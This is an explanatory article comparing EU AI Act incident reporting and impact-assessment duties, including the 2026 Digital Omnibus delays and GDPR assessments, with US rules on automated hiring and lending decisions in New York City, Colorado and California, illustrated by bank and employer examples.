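The draft's test for which breaches of rights are serious enough to report is more doubtful. The Act does not use the word "serious" for this category, but the Commission would limit it to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale", so that trivial reports do not overwhelm the authorities. The concern is reasonable, but scale is a poor measure of seriousness. If a false face match put one innocent person in jail, the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. The test also fits badly with another of the draft's examples, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan.

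The scale of discrimination is also hard to see from a single case. An applicant knows only that she was rejected, and an employer may see nothing odd in a few dozen rankings. The pattern appears when someone compares results across many applicants, which is the purpose of monitoring under Article 72, so a provider that monitors badly will find fewer incidents to report.

Other laws narrow the reporting duty further. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. A similar rule covers listed uses whose providers have equivalent duties under other EU laws. This saves companies from reporting twice, but reports of a hospital system's fatal errors and of its discrimination against older patients may go to different authorities.

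After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk from the incident and take corrective action. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include ordering a recall. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. These bodies can obtain the provider's documentation if they need it for their work, although under the Omnibus, requests made under the AI Act go through the market surveillance authority.

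Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples of such changes include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. If a system retrains itself every month, the provider might have to stop the retraining, because the next run could replace the version that caused the harm.

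The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. This avoids a conflict with Article 20, since a provider that had to leave a discriminatory tool untouched would go on harming applicants. The provider can instead take the tool offline, save a copy of the model, data and logs, notify the authority and then start repairs. But an authority notified an hour before the update has little chance to object.

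A few providers will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office is also responsible for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A CV tool from a company that trains its own model would fall under the AI Office, but one built on another company's model would usually stay with the national authority. A separate duty covers incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models themselves.

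The law required the Commission to issue its guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The draft came out almost eight weeks late, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the consultation on it closed on 7 November, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. In August 2026 Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The draft is visibly unfinished, as several of its lists end in an ellipsis and the passage on when a provider should contact its notified body stops after the introductory words.

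### If the file is missing or the report never comes

A provider that breaches its main duties, including those on documentation, logs, conformity assessment and correction, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For false or misleading answers to an authority's request, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% (Article 99). For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. If the technical documentation is missing, the authority can order the provider to produce it, and can take the system off the market if the provider does not comply.

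The Act's list of offences that carry the €15 million maximum fine does not include failing to report an incident or failing to monitor a system after sale. Member states must set their own penalties for these failures, so the penalties may differ between countries. An authority could still fine a provider that had no reporting procedure, because the Act requires one as part of every provider's quality management. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines for any breach of the Act, including failing to report an incident.

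### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the start of the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act, and the Commission will add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which cover risk management, documentation, logs, record-keeping and correction. Conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reporting are in other parts of the Act. On a literal reading, those duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. Latvijas Banka, however, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

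The later dates are the better reading because Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk. Until that rule applies, no system is high-risk, so no provider could owe a report. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports this reading. It exempts operators of systems already on the market from all of the Act's high-risk rules, including the duties on monitoring and incidents. If the CV tool turned out to discriminate in early 2027, the vendor would probably not have to report it under Article 73, though privacy and equality law would still apply.

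The exemption for existing systems has no general end date and lasts until they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the new rules start. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law firm Orrick describes the trigger as substantial modification, and recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. But the substantial modification test will be hard to apply to a system that never went through a conformity assessment, because there is no original plan to compare a change with.

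Under the exemption, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. A vendor thus has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and then to avoid major redesigns. If it does both, people applying for jobs with its private customers might never benefit from the technical file, the monitoring or the incident reports. AI products change quickly, though, so many vendors will probably redesign theirs enough to lose the exemption within a few years.

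The main argument for the delay is that companies did not yet have what they needed to comply. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to turn them into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards, the national authorities and the guidance were all late. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball) reports that the Commission missed a February deadline and published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only on 19 May 2026. That left about eleven weeks before the original start date. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what the law required, and a wrong guess would have hurt small companies most.

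The Commission first proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the standards may still not be ready in time, which could revive the same argument for postponement in 2027.

The case against the delay is that people applying for jobs and loans will wait another 16 months for protections the EU adopted in 2024, and that companies that prepared on time gain nothing over those that did not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

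The case for delay is also weaker for duties that don't depend on technical standards, such as keeping test results or reporting a death to an authority. Reporting does require an authority ready to receive the report, and some countries had been slow to set one up. But lawmakers could have required incident reporting as soon as those authorities were in place, including for systems already on the market. Regulators would then have had a record of real failures to consult while the standards were being written.

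## What EU organisations must assess before using a high-risk system

A provider's technical file describes the product, but the organisation that buys it still has to work out how the product will affect its own customers, staff or patients. EU law has two assessments for this purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data since 2018, whether or not they involve AI. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will also require some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system.

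### The data protection impact assessment

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title, requires the assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always qualify:

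- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers will normally require a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. National privacy regulators publish lists of other cases that require one. According to the lawyer Helbing in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, an organisation that decides it does not need an assessment must record that conclusion too.

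The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address them. A controller with a data protection officer must ask that officer for advice. The controller must also seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion not to.

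After launch, the controller must review the processing against the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes (Article 35(11)). An outbreak of disease or a recession can change the risk and so require a review, just as new software can. The article sets no timetable for reviews, and a controller that does not monitor its system may never notice that the risk has changed.

*Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires the controller to consult the privacy regulator before processing if the assessment shows that the processing "would result in a high risk in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Regulators take this to mean a risk that remains high after the planned safeguards. A controller therefore avoids the consultation if it judges its own safeguards sufficient, which gives it a reason to reach that judgement. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law,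 it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus another six in complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing. The UK's version of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation*, also sets the eight-week limit.

Otherwise, the controller has to share the assessment only if the regulator asks for it, and the GDPR does not require publication. A controller with a missing or inadequate assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer damage as a result can also claim compensation.

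### When the police got the assessment wrong

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police, partly because of its data protection impact assessment. The force had been scanning faces in public places and comparing them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, challenged the practice in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

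The force had written an assessment under the section of UK law that places a similar duty on the police. In it, the force concluded that the scanning did not violate the right to private life. The court disagreed, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court held that, because of this error, the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures against them.

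This part of the ruling followed almost automatically from the finding about officers' discretion, so it gives other organisations little guidance on how thorough an assessment must be. The court's reasoning about discrimination is more useful. British public bodies have a separate duty to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, and the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found the refusal understandable, but held that the force still had its own duty to find out whether the software made more of these mistakes.

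The court found that the police had breached the equality duty by not making reasonable efforts to check whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased. It declared the force's use of the cameras unlawful but imposed no fine. The equality duty does not bind private companies such as banks, but they also have difficulty checking for bias when a vendor keeps its data secret.

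### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. The version amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals. They must assess any system with a purpose listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Other private companies must do the assessment only for systems used to judge individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance.

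A city council that buys a tool for ranking CVs must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a retailer that buys the same tool does not have to. Applicants face much the same risk in both cases, and the retailer may well receive more applications. The retailer must still carry out a data protection impact assessment.

The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). It also covers only natural persons, so a bank can score a company without an Article 27 assessment.

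The assessment must contain:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

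The list does not include whether the system is necessary, so a deployer could describe every harm accurately and go ahead without explaining why it did not choose a less harmful method. Only the data protection assessment covers necessity, and any duty to ask affected people for their views also arises only there.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on its own earlier assessment or one by the provider. Reusing an assessment is sensible for a bank whose forty branches all use a system in the same way. It is riskier for a small lender to rely on the provider's assessment, since the provider does not know the lender's customers or how its staff treat a low score.

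The deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the listed elements has changed or gone out of date. The duty therefore depends on the deployer's own opinion, and there is no periodic review to prompt an update.

The deployer must send the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. The deployer does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 does not expressly require it to send later updates, so the authority's copy may describe a system the bank no longer uses. Public authorities, other than police, migration, asylum and border authorities, must enter a summary of the findings in the EU database. Private companies have no such duty, and an applicant refused a loan has no right under Article 27 to read the bank's assessment.

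The Act also sets no maximum fine specifically for a missing assessment. The offences that carry the €15 million maximum include breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not breaches of Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states must therefore set the penalty themselves. The separate fine for misleading information applies to answers to an authority's request, so it may not cover a false assessment that the deployer submitted without being asked.

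The official template is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the questionnaire with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the order of the six elements above. An explanatory notice sets out who must carry out the assessment and when. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

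### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores applicants for personal loans. The vendor first sold it in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 550 and passes borderline cases to its staff.

The bank starts with the data protection assessment, because the scores lead to decisions that seriously affect people. It describes the data, such as income, past repayments and account transactions, and then has to explain why it needs each kind. Transactions may improve the predictions slightly, but they also reveal visits to a pharmacy or donations to a church, so the bank might conclude that income and repayment history are enough. The risks include leaked data, refusals based on somebody else's debts, and lower scores for people who have done nothing wrong. To address these risks, the bank might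 offer a way to correct errors and a review by an employee who can approve the loan.

For the fundamental rights assessment, the bank describes where in the lending process the score appears and how many applications it expects. It identifies groups who may score badly, such as young adults and recent immigrants with short credit histories. It explains who will check doubtful scores, and what it will do if one group receives far more refusals than its repayment record justifies.

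The bank cannot complete either document alone:

| What the assessments need | What the bank can find out | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data suit its customers | Its customers' ages, incomes and credit histories | Where the data came from and which groups are missing |
| Accuracy for different groups | Repayment by people who received loans | Test results for each group |
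| Reasons for a low score | The applicant's data and the score | Which factors the model weighs, and how |
| Whether oversight works | How often staff overrule a score | Known failures that staff should look for |
| Effects of an update | Refusal rates before and after | The date, the new version and what changed |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to include in the instructions for use some of the information that deployers need for their assessments. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it creates risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 26 requires deployers to use this information in their data protection assessments. But a bank using a lending system, for example, has no general right to see the technical file, and the instructions describe the vendor's tests, which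 may have used data on borrowers in another country.

The bank can see who fails to repay only among the people it lends to. If the system wrongly refuses immigrants who would have repaid, those mistakes never appear in the bank's records, and more monitoring would not reveal them. To estimate how often this happens, the bank would have to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, or find out whether people it refused went on to repay other lenders.

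Testing for ethnic bias also requires data that banks seldom hold. Article 4a in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives deployers the same limited permission as providers to use sensitive data for such tests. It does not require deployers to look for bias, so a bank that worries about what it might find can choose not to test.

### When the vendor replaces the model

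A year later the vendor installs a new model that predicts defaults better overall. The share of applicants under 25 who score below 550 rises from 30% to 42%. The bank has changed nothing, but it now refuses loans to many more young people.

If the replacement is a substantial modification, the vendor must repeat the conformity assessment. The bank's next use is then arguably the first use of a new system, which would require a new fundamental rights assessment. If the bank responds by moving its cut-off to 520, it has changed its own lending process and should update both documents.

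Responsibility is much less clear if the vendor planned for the new model in its original file and the model passes the tests set out there. The vendor then does not need a new conformity assessment. The instructions must mention changes planned at the outset, so the bank would have known that an update might come. The vendor would also have to correct any accuracy figures that were no longer true. But the Act contains no separate rule requiring the vendor to warn existing customers before a planned update or test the new model on their applicants.

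The bank has to update its fundamental rights assessment only if it considers that one of the six elements has changed. These include the specific risks but not the model's version. A rise of twelve percentage points in refusals for young people should count as a change in risk, but the bank has to notice it first. The bank may reasonably assume that the vendor checked the model, while the vendor assumes that customers monitor their own refusal rates. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how a system operates, but financial institutions satisfy that duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, which were not written for this purpose.

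The GDPR is firmer, because it requires the bank to carry out a review when the risk changes, even if the bank doesn't think it has. A bank that never checked its refusal rates would have a weak defence for failing to do so. The GDPR also requires the vendor to help with the assessment if it runs the system on the bank's behalf and handles applicants' data, but not if it only supplies software for the bank's own computers.

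The bank could settle most of this in its contract. It could insist on a month's notice of any new model, with test results for each group. It could then run both models on the same past applications before switching, and would have seen the rise from 30% to 42% before anyone was refused. A large bank can probably get these terms, but a small credit union may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

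If the vendor had first sold the system in November 2027, the exemption for older systems would have covered both the vendor and the bank, and the bank would not have had to do an Article 27 assessment when it started using the system. A new model might count as a significant change in design and end the exemption. The bank might not learn of the change. If it did, it would write its first fundamental rights assessment for a system it had already been using for a year.

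### Whether the two assessments duplicate each other

One objection to requiring both assessments is that the bank has to describe the same system, the same applicants and many of the same risks twice. The GDPR assessment covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include discrimination as well as privacy. Preparing two documents means paying two sets of lawyers' fees, and the documents may contradict each other. They also go to different regulators, although the privacy regulator may never see the GDPR assessment.

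The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by amending Article 27, which originally said that the fundamental rights assessment should "complement" the data protection one. The new version allows the deployer to refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the official template must allow for this. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, goes further by combining the two assessments in one 64-page document, with separate questions on whether each is required.

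This change seems reasonable because it removes repetition without removing any of the six elements, although campaign groups opposed the Omnibus as a whole and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that it weakens the AI Act. The duties also differ enough to justify keeping both. Under the GDPR, the bank must assess whether it needs the data at all. Under Article 27, it must explain how staff will supervise the system and what happens when it harms someone. Every completed Article 27 assessment also goes to an authority, whereas most data protection assessments never leave the organisation. The danger is that a bank copies long passages on encryption from its data protection assessment and writes very little about discrimination.

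The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, announced a draft of its own template in April in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). Comments closed on 9 June, and the regulators plan to adopt the final version or make their national forms compatible with it (EDPB, 2026). Two common templates would save a bank with branches in ten countries a good deal of work, particularly if the two bodies used the same headings where their questions overlap.

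There is little direct evidence on how good these assessments are. No Article 27 assessment is due yet, and controllers rarely publish their data protection assessments, so outsiders cannot examine them as researchers have examined Canada's. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a report that the Agency for Fundamental Rights published in January 2026, based on interviews with AI developers, vendors and users. The report covers education, employment, migration, policing and public benefits, but not lending. Interviews can show what people find difficult, but not whether their finished assessments would have predicted any harm.

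ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission for meaningful public consultation on the template for fundamental rights impact assessments and for guidance to accompany it. In May 2026 the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote a note on these assessments for researchers on EU-funded projects, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

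Canada's questionnaire combines all its scores into one percentage, so low scores for data and project risks can offset a serious effect on somebody's rights. Under the four-level method, a bank could not use strong data security to offset a high risk of discrimination. The bank could still rate that risk too low, and the supervisor would need its refusal rates to find out.

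## US rules on automated decisions: New York City, Colorado and California

American rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing come mainly from cities and states, and they differ on when a company must check its software. New York City lets an employer use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required an assessment every year and after every significant change, but voted to replace it before enforcing it. California requires a risk assessment before a company starts processing personal data and an update within 45 days of a material change.

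### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such software must obtain a bias audit, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. The audit requirement took effect in July 2023 and made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

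The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it would not detect a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. Its core is a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves to the next stage, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply:

| Group | Applicants | Moved to next stage | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
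|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish its 0.73 and keep using the tool. But under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published figure.

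Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, which can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is then 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

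The law also doesn't require a new audit when the model changes. If the vendor retrains the model a week after the audit, the employer can still rely on the old result for the rest of the year.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

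These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool or have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Consumer Reports notes in *New Research*, its summary of the findings, that other research suggests many hiring tools fall below that threshold. The researchers therefore suspected that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. A company's lawyers might well prefer a small fine for a missing audit to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. But employers may also have dropped tools that did badly, which would mean the law was working, and the published audits can't distinguish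 between these explanations.

The fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use without an audit could in theory lead to fines of over half a million dollars if the city detected the violations.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. The audit shows that the agency missed problems that another public body could find. It does not show that half of employers break the law, because the breaches are only potential and one company may account for several.

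The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His office's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can do little to help. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

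### What Colorado passed in 2024

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education or health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available.

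The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its known limitations, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. After a modification, it also had to state how closely the deployer's use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses. This requirement might have revealed that an employer had started using a hiring tool to decide promotions.

The act defined such a modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Changes from a system's continued learning did not count if the first assessment had provided for them, much as in the EU. Focusing on discrimination was sensible, but it meant that a deployer had to partly assess a change to find out whether it needed an assessment.

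Deployers had to keep the latest assessment and all earlier ones for at least three years after they stopped using the system, so an investigator could have compared assessments from before and after a change. The attorney general could demand the documents, but the public had no right to see them.

A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Developers had the same deadline, and had to report even systems that were only "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The penalty was $20,000 per violation. The EU allows only 15 days for most breaches of fundamental rights. Colorado's 90 days began only on discovery, so a company that never tested for discrimination would have had little to report.

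### Postponement, lawsuit and replacement

Business groups opposed the act from the start. The Denver Chamber's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) objected to the heavy duties on developers and deployers and to the lack of a chance to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Governor Jared Polis shared some of these concerns but signed the bill.

Colorado legislators could not agree on substantive changes to the state's AI law in 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. In a special session that August, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left any changes to its duties for later.

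In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that Colorado was unconstitutionally regulating business outside its borders. The company, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then jointly asked the court to pause the case. In their motion, quoted by the news site StateScoop, Weiser promised not to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred penalties and investigations for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

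Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive". The new law repeals the old provisions, but only from 1 January 2027. The duty to write impact assessments, which took effect on 30 June, is therefore still formally part of Colorado law in December 2026. It has no practical force, because only the attorney general can enforce it and he has promised not to.

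From January, little of the assessment regime remains:

| Duty in the 2024 act | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Yearly impact assessment | Removed |
| New assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification | Removed, but developers must notify deployers of material updates |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
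| Keep assessments for three years after the system's last use | Keep compliance records for three years after each decision |
| Notice, correction of data and human review for consumers | Kept in revised form |

Colorado's new law requires a vendor to notify deployers of an update if it knows, or should know, that the update is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank in the earlier example might get no warning of a planned update to its credit model. Colorado's notice is due "within a reasonable time", however, which could be after the bank has used the updated model to refuse people credit.

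Within 30 days, the deployer must give a person refused a loan or a job a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it. On request, the deployer must also give the tool's name, developer and version number, if it has them. Developers must keep version identifiers and logs of changes. An investigator could therefore learn which version contributed to a refusal, but might find no record that anyone had tested that version for bias.

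Colorado's attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires in 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies received time to correct violations. These reports will give Colorado better enforcement figures than New York City has had.

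### Whether the replacement is a fair exchange

Supporters of the new approach can argue that it keeps the parts of the 2024 act that people could use themselves. An applicant who is turned down for a job because of a wrong entry in a database can correct the entry and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act gave applicants similar rights, but it didn't give them a right to see the impact assessment, which the new law no longer requires. Employers also avoid paying for a yearly assessment that might go unread.

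But individual explanations cannot reveal discrimination that appears only when somebody compares many applicants' results, and the new law no longer requires anyone to make that comparison. Employers can still face discrimination lawsuits, which gives them some incentive to check but also a reason to avoid creating evidence, as the New York researchers suspected. On balance, Colorado kept the rights that help a person correct a specific error but weakened the means of finding patterns of discrimination.

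Industry and advocacy groups were less divided over the bill than this suggests. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists those who testified at a Senate hearing on 5 May. The civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill. Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, a union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The summary gives no reasons for these positions, and some supporters may just have thought this was the best bill they could get.

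### California's privacy risk assessments

California requires risk assessments in the regulations under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which is separate from its law on frontier models. The rules received final approval in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A business must assess several kinds of risky processing, including selling personal information and using automated technology for a "significant decision" about employment, lending, housing, education or health care. In the assessment, the business weighs the benefits of the processing against its dangers, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

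The California act covers only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It also exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so lending decisions at many banks may not require an assessment. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

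Under section 7155 of the regulations, a business must complete the assessment before it starts the processing, review it at least every three years, and update it as necessary. After a material change, the business has 45 calendar days to update the assessment, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits, and Risk Governance*. A change is material if it creates new harms, makes known ones worse or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. The business must keep each version for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

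Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 (Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025)). An employer that introduced a hiring tool in December 2025 can therefore use it for two years without an assessment, but one that introduced the same tool in January 2026 had to complete the assessment first.

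Businesses must send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary of their risk assessments by 1 April 2028, covering 2026 and 2027, and then every year. With it they send an executive's attestation that they carried out the required assessments. The summary gives the number of assessments and the categories of data involved, but not the business's conclusions. The public sees neither the summary nor the full report, which the agency or the state's attorney general can demand. The business must then provide it within 30 calendar days, according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*.

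Yearly submissions from every covered business at least help the agency decide which companies to question. An obvious candidate would be a large employer that reports no assessments of automated decisions but mentions AI screening in its job advertisements. New York's agency has no such list of businesses. The attestation also makes a named executive answerable for a false statement. No submissions are due yet, so it is too early to know whether the agency will use them to choose which companies to question.

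### One update under each rule

Suppose an employer uses the same hiring tool in all three places and completes its audit and assessments on 10 January 2027. At that point the tool moves 30% of men and 28% of women to the next stage, an impact ratio of 0.93. On 1 March the vendor installs a new model, and the share of women who advance falls to 20%, which lowers the ratio to 0.67.

| Rule | What has to happen | Latest date |
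|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer obtains a new audit | 10 January 2028 |
| Colorado, under the 2024 act | The employer would have completed a new impact assessment | 30 May 2027 |
| Colorado, under the 2026 act | The vendor notifies the employer | A "reasonable time" |
| California | The employer updates its risk assessment | 15 April 2027 |

In New York, the employer could keep displaying a ratio of 0.93 for ten months while the tool's actual ratio was 0.67. California's deadline is much better, but the tool could still reject applicants for six weeks before it. None of these rules requires a new assessment before the new model goes into use, whereas the EU's AI Act will require one for a substantial modification.

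### Who decides that the duty applies

These dates matter in practice only if the employer accepts that the rule covers its tool. New York City's law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's regulations limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override a human's conclusion. An employer that weights the software's score at 30%, and the interview and work experience at 35% each, could decide that it needs no audit. It does not have to publish that decision or send it to anyone. Canadian government departments also assess their own systems, using a questionnaire, but they have to publish the answers.

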